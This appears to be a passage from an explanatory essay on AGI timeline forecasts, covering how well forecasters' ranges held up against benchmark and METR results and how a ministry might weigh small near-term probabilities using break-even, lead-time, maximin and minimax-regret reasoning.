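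The panel's next test used a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of work for a human expert. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what that length would be by the end of the year at an 80 per cent success rate. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

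The expert and superforecaster medians would then be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland had estimated in April that this measure was doubling every four and a half months. At that rate, it would pass ten hours by the end of December.

The measurements are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at an unspecified lower success rate, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The range for a forecast of such a number needs to cover measurement error as well as uncertainty about AI.

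### Ranges that cannot all be right

An analyst can sometimes detect overconfidence before the outcome is known. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) reviewed his readers' answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, for which he had requested 90 per cent intervals. One question asked what percentage of human participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half would miss whatever the result was.

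On one question, this could happen even to well-calibrated people, because everyone may share the same wrong assumption. Over many questions, 90 per cent of their ranges should contain the answer. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all his questions, so his readers cannot reach that figure whatever happens by 2030. Some of these volunteers may have answered in a hurry, but anyone unsure about the contest could have entered a range of 0 to 100.

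If a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals contain the truth only half the time, and the misses fall equally on both sides, then the chance of arrival by her 5 per cent date is really 25 per cent.

Metaculus forecasts with known outcomes had a similar problem. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions for which the community had given a range covering the middle half of its probability. Eight outcomes should have fallen inside, but only two did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated ranges would do that badly about once in 500 times. Both successes were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, a number that changes fairly smoothly from year to year.

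### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some older ranges held up much better. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the experts' 90 per cent intervals had failed only once by the time of writing. The experts had been 90 per cent sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, but it had not. Disagreement within such a large panel may have made its ranges wider than most individuals' ranges.

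Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were too high and others were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results at the end of the year. The group had short timelines, as half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
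|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
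| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results. People who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a year of results gave no reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the forecasters were unusually bullish.

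*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, which its creators Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by calculating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. In February they put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by July at about 75 per cent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, but its revenue rate ended the year at about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

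At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The takeoff the scenario placed in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

This record shows that the scenario was too fast, but it doesn't show that its writers' ranges were too narrow. They had presented the scenario as faster than their median, so progress at two thirds or three quarters of its speed is close to what they should have expected. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 65 per cent in February. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 per cent.

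### How far a forecast should move

Large swings in a forecast are another sign that its range was too narrow, and an analyst can check for them without waiting for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Next year's evidence may raise or lower that figure, but she cannot expect it to rise on average. If she expected next year's figure to average 8 per cent, her forecast should already be 8 per cent.

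This limits how often small probabilities can become large ones. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance, and c is the chance that her figure will reach 50 per cent before the outcome is known. Then c × 50 per cent cannot exceed 5 per cent, so c is at most 10 per cent. A forecaster whose 5 per cent claims become 50 per cent claims much more often than that was putting too little probability in her tails.

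Dates have a similar limit. Suppose her mean arrival date is 10 years away, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Her mean moves each time she learns something. If she squares each move and adds up the squares until AGI arrives, the expected total is the variance of her current forecast, here 5² = 25, because her uncertainty must disappear by then and can do so only through these moves. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 2 years should expect a total of 4. A single shift of 3.5 years adds 12.25, about half the first forecaster's expected total and three times the second's.

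The limit is exact for means but only approximate for medians, so it gives only a rough check of the Metaculus forecasts. According to Hadshar, the community's median for strong AGI was 2040 in October 2022. The median for its demanding question on general AI later moved 3.6 years, from April 2030 to November 2033. Beforehand, the 25 per cent date was three and a half years earlier than the median, which on a normal curve means a standard deviation of about 5.2 years and a variance of 27. The square of the shift, about 13, is nearly half that variance. The shift was large but not implausible, and some of it came from time passing without AGI or from different people answering. The median for Metaculus' "weakly general" question hardly moved over a similar period, from 2028 in October 2022 to October 2027 at the end of 2025.

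The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. In December 2025 it pushed its dates back, putting superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The following April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

On 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based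 forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert AI, the milestone on Kokotajlo's curve, will arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo gave 2027 as the date by which it had a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If he gave it 10 per cent by the end of that year, a coherent forecaster in his position had at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising that probability to 50 per cent. If he gave it 20 per cent, the limit is two in five.

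Others were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast, and he thinks that people who made big changes had earlier forecasts that were wrong.

However, the event given a 4 per cent chance may not have happened. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's calculation relies on tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period of comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot examine it. The 4 per cent came from a model, and a forecaster who allowed for the model being wrong would have given a higher probability.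 Still, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that the group had become somewhat more confident less than three months before its largest revision of the year.

### From benchmark surprises to arrival dates

When AI passes a test years earlier than forecasters expected, their range for that test was probably too narrow. This does not mean that AGI is closer by the same number of years, because nobody knows how well the tests track progress towards it. Erdil has long timelines partly for this reason. Epoch AI describes him as expecting rapid gains on benchmarks but considering them a poor guide to that progress.

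Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years. After a run of surprising benchmark results, she would raise that to 25 per cent if she were sure that benchmarks track AGI. If she thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that they do, she should raise it to 17.5 per cent, halfway between the two.

Data on real work inside AI companies have strengthened the case for doubt in one respect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the tasks AI models completed with an 80 per cent success rate were about nine minutes long at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that models can complete by a factor of more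 than 100.

A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or roughly two and a half years at Lifland's rate of one every four and a half months. Naam replies that real-world performance is improving much more slowly, so the gap is growing. He and METR also measured different things. AI assistants that complete only short tasks by themselves may still speed up a company's progress, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI in this way.

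### What a wider range does to the next two years

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of ten years and a 90 per cent interval from 4 to 25 years. A lognormal curve fits this exactly, because 4 is as far below 10 in proportion as 25 is above it. Her listeners may suspect that such intervals contain the truth less often than she claims. They can keep her median and her two end dates but assign less probability to the range between them. If they think it deserves only 50 per cent, for example, the curve's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale becomes

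s = ln(10 / 4) / 0.674 = 1.36,

compared with 0.56 for the original forecast.

| Probability that the range from 4 to 25 years is right | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as stated | 0.2% | 5% | 11% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 10% | 17% |
| 70% | 3.4% | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 12% | 25% | 30% |

The five-year probability nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, while the two-year probability rises about sixtyfold. A ministry that wants to know about the next two years therefore depends heavily on how well the forecaster judges her own uncertainty. There is too little evidence to say which row is right. The researchers' 2016 ranges support the top row, while the answers from Carlini's readers support the bottom row. For a single forecaster who has not shown good calibration, however, 80 or 70 per cent seems a safer assumption than 90.

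Widening the range lowers the chance of arrival within two years for a forecaster who expects AGI very soon. If her median is one year away and her range has the same proportions, from about five months to two and a half years, her forecast implies an 89 per cent chance within two years. If the range should carry only 50 per cent confidence, that chance falls to 70 per cent. This correction assumes that her dates are as likely to be too early as too late. Someone whose past forecasts were all too early should instead move probability to later dates, which would also lower her chance of arrival in the next two years.

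## What a small near-term probability should change in a decision

Correcting a ministry's estimate of the chance of AGI within two years from 0.2 to 3.4 per cent matters only if the ministry would act differently at the higher figure. To decide whether it should, the ministry has to weigh the cost of preparing against the probability of early arrival and the harm that preparation would prevent.

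### The break-even probability

Suppose an emergency plan costs C and protects the country for the next two years. If AGI arrives in that time and there is no plan, the average loss is L, counting the futures in which nothing goes wrong as well as the disasters. The plan averts a share e of that loss. If p is the chance of arrival within two years, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while preparing has an expected cost of C + p × (1 − e) × L. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average if

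p × e × L > C,

and the break-even probability is C / (e × L). With a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and a plan that averts half of it, this is 1/50, or 2 per cent.

For the forecast of "ten years, give or take five", the rescaled normal curve gave a 3.3 per cent chance of early arrival and the gamma gave 0.9 per cent. If the ministry believes the normal curve, it should prepare, because the plan costs 1 and would save 1.65 on average. If it believes the gamma, it should wait, because the plan would save only 0.45.

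The choice of curve matters only when the threshold lies between the probabilities that the different curves give. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would drop to 0.2 per cent and the gamma figure would also justify the plan. If the loss were 30, the threshold would rise to 6.7 per cent, above the probability from any of the standard families. A ministry that works out its threshold first may therefore not need to choose between the curves.

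It may also be less sure of the share of the loss the plan would avert than of p, since few people could estimate that share with confidence for a plan nobody has used. If the plan averts a quarter of the loss instead of half, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent, and the probability from the normal curve is no longer high enough to justify the plan.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. American agencies typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. His main example assumes a 1 per cent risk that AI causes human extinction after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.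 Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years.

The probability in this model is the chance of extinction, not of AGI. A 10 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it arrives, gives Jones's 1 per cent. Optimal spending in the model falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if the risk stays at 1 per cent but spending is one-fifth as effective. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. Optimal spending was zero in a third of them, but the average across all of them was 8.1 per cent of GDP. His results depend on assumed figures for effectiveness, so they are better evidence that large spending could be justified than that any particular amount is right.

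### Measures that take years to prepare

The emergency plan starts working at once. Many useful measures don't, and for them the chance of arrival within two years is the wrong number. Suppose the ministry wants inspectors who can check the safety of AI systems, and training them takes four years. Money spent today buys two years of inspections, in years five and six. If AGI arrives before year four, the money is wasted. The ministry therefore needs the chance of arrival between years four and six:

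| Shape, with mean 10 and SD 5 | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Between years 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, past removed | 3.3% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Gamma | 0.9% | 7.9% | 14% |
| Lognormal | 0.08% | 4.4% | 15% |

If the inspectors have the same cost and effectiveness as the emergency plan, the threshold is again 2 per cent, and training should start now under every curve. The case for the inspectors is strongest under the lognormal, where the case for the emergency plan was weakest. A ministry could reasonably reject the emergency plan because AGI is unlikely within two years, but it would be wrong to reject the inspectors for that reason.

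An early arrival also leaves less time for preparation to work. If the danger in Jones's main example comes after five years instead of ten, the best yearly spending rises only slightly, to 16.9 per cent of GDP. Five years of that spending removes 44 per cent of the removable risk, compared with 67 per cent in the ten-year case.

People who worried about AI used to base their case for starting early more on lead time than on early arrival dates. *Broad timelines* recounts that those whose "short" timelines were 10 to 20 years argued for starting immediately because preparation could take so long. Colbourn's deadline for a treaty is also based on lead time.

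### Ord's advice on planning

Ord's essay *Broad timelines* is mostly about what to do with a broad range of dates. The mayor in his volcano example planned only for the outcome that suited him. Ord also rejects waiting until the experts agree, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only rushed and crude responses will be possible.

If Lifland and his colleagues are right that AI could replace all of a company's researchers in 2027, a government that waited for their latest evidence to start training inspectors has waited too long.

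Ord recommends hedging by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little in this way. People who already work on AI risk may do it too much, and he suspects some of them are effectively betting on early arrival, although he admits nobody can see the whole range of their work.

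Ord's main example is a book. Planning it, finding a publisher, writing it and waiting for it to influence people takes about five years. Given his 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. He once doubted whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, because he thought AGI might come too soon. There was enough time, and he now meets people who say the book inspired them to work on those risks.

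The same reasoning applies to any project that takes t years and is worthless if AI arrives first: its expected value is multiplied by 1 − F(t). On the lognormal through Ord's early dates, a one-year project keeps 99 per cent of its value and a ten-year project keeps 57 per cent. The ten-year project is therefore the better choice if, when completed before AI arrives, it would do at least 1.7 times as much good as the one-year project. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

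The book looks much worse on Kokotajlo's curve. His median was 2030, and he gave top-expert AI a 63 per cent chance of arriving by January 2033, so a book begun in March 2026 would keep between 37 and 50 per cent of its value.

A project can still be useful if AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that researchers could ask capable AI systems to continue an incomplete line of safety research. Without that starting point, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument applies more to research than to a book or a career in government, and it holds only if people can trust the AI systems to do the work.

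Late arrival creates its own problems for planners, because the world will have changed. Ord writes that the main companies and politicians will probably still be familiar in 2028. By 2035, though, a crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, China might have overtaken the West in making chips, and unemployment might have made the public much more willing to regulate AI. Advice tailored to today's corporate and government leaders would then be much less useful. Ord also warns against statements that would discredit people concerned about AI if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

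### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with many of Ord's points but argued that most people in the field should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at perhaps 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. At those odds, a five-year project that had to finish before full automation would keep half its value. Deferring to other experts would widen his range and move his median later, but it would also raise his probability for very early dates, so he didn't think deferring changed much.

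Most of his argument would hold with lower probabilities. He thinks a given amount of work does more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and because it is easier to design a useful measure for a world that resembles today's. He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce, and thinks people reason better about concrete, immediate problems. He expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

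One reader of Greenblatt's comment doubted that focusing on early arrival does so little harm if AI comes late. The reader pointed out that AI companies use the prospect of early AGI to justify pushing ahead themselves. Greenblatt had been more open to a different objection, that much of the work should aim at making the future go well once humanity has avoided disaster, and that this work matters more if AI comes late. He did not agree with it but was very uncertain.

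Suppose that work aimed at the next five years does m times as much good, if AI arrives in that time, as work aimed at later dates does if AI arrives later. Someone choosing between them should prefer the early dates if

p × m > 1 − p, or m > (1 − p) / p.

With Greenblatt's 50 per cent, any advantage for early work is enough. With Ord's 20 per cent, early work has to do four times as much good, and with a probability of 5 per cent, nineteen times. Greenblatt and Ord forecast different milestones, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how both could give sensible advice based on their own numbers. Ord accepts that the problem's current neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

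The formula suits one person making one choice. A funder or a whole field can divide its effort, and probably should, because the hundredth person working on early-arrival scenarios is likely to add less than the first.

### Leverage as a weight on the dates

A post in the newsletter Multiplier applies such weights to a career decision. It uses the dates of the decisions that will matter most for how AI turns out, rather than the date of AGI, because some of these decisions will come before AGI and others well after it. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed the shares in the second column below. The post multiplies each share by a guess at leverage, meaning how much difference a person's work can make in that period, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

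| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In the example, a student is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and then make her 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. Without the leverage weights, she gains 40 per cent of the 45 points for 2029 to 2036, or 18 points, and gives up the 15 points before 2029, so the degree is narrowly worthwhile. With the weights, she gains about 17 points and gives up 44.

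The leverage figures are very uncertain because they come from a crude reuse of an internal survey about a slightly different question. According to the post, they may be totally wrong. But the early multiplier does not have to be near three to change this student's decision. If the multiplier for 2029 to 2036 stays at one, the degree stops being worthwhile once the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 18/15, or 1.2.

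Work aimed at early arrival may not have more leverage than work aimed at later arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares three possible dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. By the note's two estimates, the future after an avoided takeover is roughly 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

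Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy makers who can start immediately meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't put tens of billions of dollars to good use in a year or two, so funders should pay more attention to dates around 2035. People working on other aspects of the future, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, may have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could reverse its ranking of the dates by value. But its distinction between people and money seems sound, and applying a single multiplier to everyone would ignore it.

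### Measures that suit any forecast

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think these calculations are the wrong basis for choosing what to do. If a small change in the forecast would make someone abandon a measure, they argue, the measure was probably fragile. They favour a pause because the case for it does not depend on whether AGI is two or ten years away. They also complain that people drop good projects that would mature in 2029 and lose months looking for faster ones, which are usually worse.

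By the break-even rule, a measure suits every forecast in a set if p × e × L exceeds C even for the lowest p. In the ministry's example, the lognormal figure of 0.08 per cent justifies a plan that averts half the loss only if it costs less than 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the original cost. Keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call at each AI company might cost that little. A pause would cost more, and how much more depends on how long it lasts and what benefits people would otherwise have received. Someone who expects dangerous AI only after several decades could accept the campaigners' reasoning and still object to pausing now.

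Some possible curves put the chance of arrival within two years at zero, so a measure that only protects against arrival that early can't pass the test for every curve. A measure passes more easily if it has other benefits. Better security against hackers, for instance, would protect companies and hospitals whether or not anyone builds AGI.

Forecasts also help people decide which measures to focus on and persuade officials with many other problems. The campaigners' warning applies best to small changes in a forecast. A six-month shift in the median should rarely end a five-year project, because it changes the chance of finishing in time by only a few percentage points.

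### Decisions with several distributions

If the ministry's advisers disagree about the distribution, it can average their probabilities, as Davidson did when he combined his different ways of counting trials. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University who reviewed Davidson's report, objected that averaging hides how little anyone knows. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both get a 50 per cent chance of heads, although a careful person might treat bets on them differently. Halpern wanted Davidson to keep a set of distributions and consider how to make decisions with it.

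Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate the problem with a robot that falls down a staircase while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cupcake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check at some cost. If both possibilities are equally likely, checking has the highest expected value. If one has a probability of 51 per cent, either continuing or going back is better than checking, depending on which possibility is more likely. The robot's decision therefore depends heavily on a one-point difference in a probability that it has no real basis for.

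The ministry is in a similar position. Suppose it gives equal weight to three curves that fit "ten years, give or take five". The table shows the expected cost of each choice, using the original assumptions of a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and half the loss averted.

| | Lognormal (0.08%) | Gamma (0.9%) | Rescaled normal (3.3%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1.04 | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.71 | 2.65 |
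| Wait | 0.08 | 0.90 | 3.30 | 1.43 | 3.30 |

Waiting costs less on average, because the average probability of 1.4 per cent is below the 2 per cent threshold. Under an alternative rule, maximin expected utility, the ministry would compare the choices by how each does under the distribution that is worst for it. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out the principles that lead to this rule. It favours preparing, because the worst case costs 2.65 for preparing and 3.30 for waiting.

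In this example, the decision under maximin depends only on the curve with the highest chance of early arrival. If one adviser in a hundred submits a curve with a 3.3 per cent chance of early arrival, the ministry has to prepare, whatever the other ninety-nine submit.

Minimax regret accounts for both kinds of mistake. A choice's regret is how much worse it does than the best alternative under the same distribution, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret from preparing is 1.04 − 0.08 = 0.96, if the lognormal is right, and the largest from waiting is 3.30 − 2.65 = 0.65, if the normal is right. Under this rule, the ministry should therefore wait. For a choice between preparing and waiting, the rule is equivalent to comparing the threshold with the midpoint between the lowest and highest probabilities, here 1.7 per cent.

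Cautious rules do not always favour preparation. In reply to Halpern, Davidson imagined an investment in AI safety that pays 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing pays 1 either way. AGI is near in only one of five equally weighted distributions, so investing is worth 0.6 on average, less than the 1 from not investing. Minimax regret favours investing, because the largest regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing. Maximin favours not investing, because the worst result is an investment that turns out to be useless. The ministry's example gave the opposite pattern because its worst result was an early arrival.

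Halpern prefers to multiply each regret by a weight that reflects how much trust the distribution deserves. If the ministry trusts the lognormal half as much as each of the other two, its regret of 0.96 counts as 0.48. The largest weighted regret from preparing is then 0.55, from the gamma, less than the 0.65 from waiting, so the ministry should prepare.

Halpern and Leung adjust the weights according to how well each distribution predicted events. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance each year, another gives it 1 per cent, and both start with a weight of 1. After five years without AGI, the higher forecast's weight falls to 0.59 / 0.95 = 0.62. With enough evidence, only the most accurate distribution keeps much weight, and the rule gives the same answers as ordinary expected utility. But this updating assumes a stable process, like repeated tosses of the same coin. AI research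 changes from year to year and AGI arrives once, so the ministry will probably have to decide long before one distribution holds most of the weight.

The choice of curves may matter more than the choice of rule. The normal curve adjusted to keep its stated mean and standard deviation gave 4.6 per cent. If the ministry adds that curve to the other three, the average probability rises to 2.2 per cent, and the ministry would prepare under all three unweighted rules. Yet the added curve is only another version of the bell curve already in the set. Before choosing a rule, the ministry should check whether its curves represent different views of how AGI might come about or repeat the same view.

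In the original example, waiting beats preparing by only 0.29 on average, so the choice of decision rule makes little difference. The ministry might do better to look for a third option, as the robot could. A partial plan that costs 0.2 and averts a fifth of the loss breaks even at 1 per cent, and the average of the three curves is high enough to justify it. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities. The advisers could also say which evidence would change their minds and how soon it might arrive.

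### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Under the break-even rule, any probability above zero justifies any cost if the loss is large enough. With a loss of a trillion, the ministry's threshold is 1 in 500 billion, and nobody could show that the chance of some strange disaster next year is lower than that. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* describes a stranger who promises an enormous reward in exchange for someone's wallet. If the victim doubts him, he can increase the promised reward faster than its probability falls. Maximin is even more vulnerable to this problem, because a single far-fetched distribution can determine the decision without being discounted at all.

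Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100, and with practice even 1 in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Most of the near-term probabilities in the AI debate, including the lognormal's 0.08 per cent, are large enough for people to reason about.

A probability can be large enough to consider and still have no good basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are speculation presented as numbers. They accept that solid evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and note that governments spend little effort on alien invasions. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates. A reader of AI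 Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that forecasts too unreliable to support restrictions on AI also can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

The reader's reply is correct but incomplete, because a government cannot give every unreliable number the same attention. People can debate early AGI using at least some evidence, such as benchmark results and the pace of work inside AI companies, and some of the forecasters have records that others can check. These are reasons to take a 3 per cent estimate more seriously than a stranger's promise, but not to trust it to the nearest percentage point.

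For an individual, the relevant probability is even smaller, because she has to multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that her work prevents it. Greenblatt points out that few people would call it Pascalian to buy a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the ticket were worth more on average than it cost. People don't usually call it Pascalian to vote either, or to campaign for a policy that might make nuclear war less likely.

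Limiting the size of the possible loss also keeps a tiny probability from automatically justifying large spending. Jones counts only people who are already alive, and values their remaining lives at a large but finite multiple of yearly consumption. The optimal spending in his model can therefore be zero even when there is a 0.1 per cent risk that everyone dies. When he adds a future generation as large as the present one, average optimal spending in his simulations rises from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which it is zero falls from 33 to 15 per cent. Someone who counts septillions of future people would find that almost any risk justifies almost any expense, so an estimate of the chance of AGI in the next two years would hardly affect their decision.
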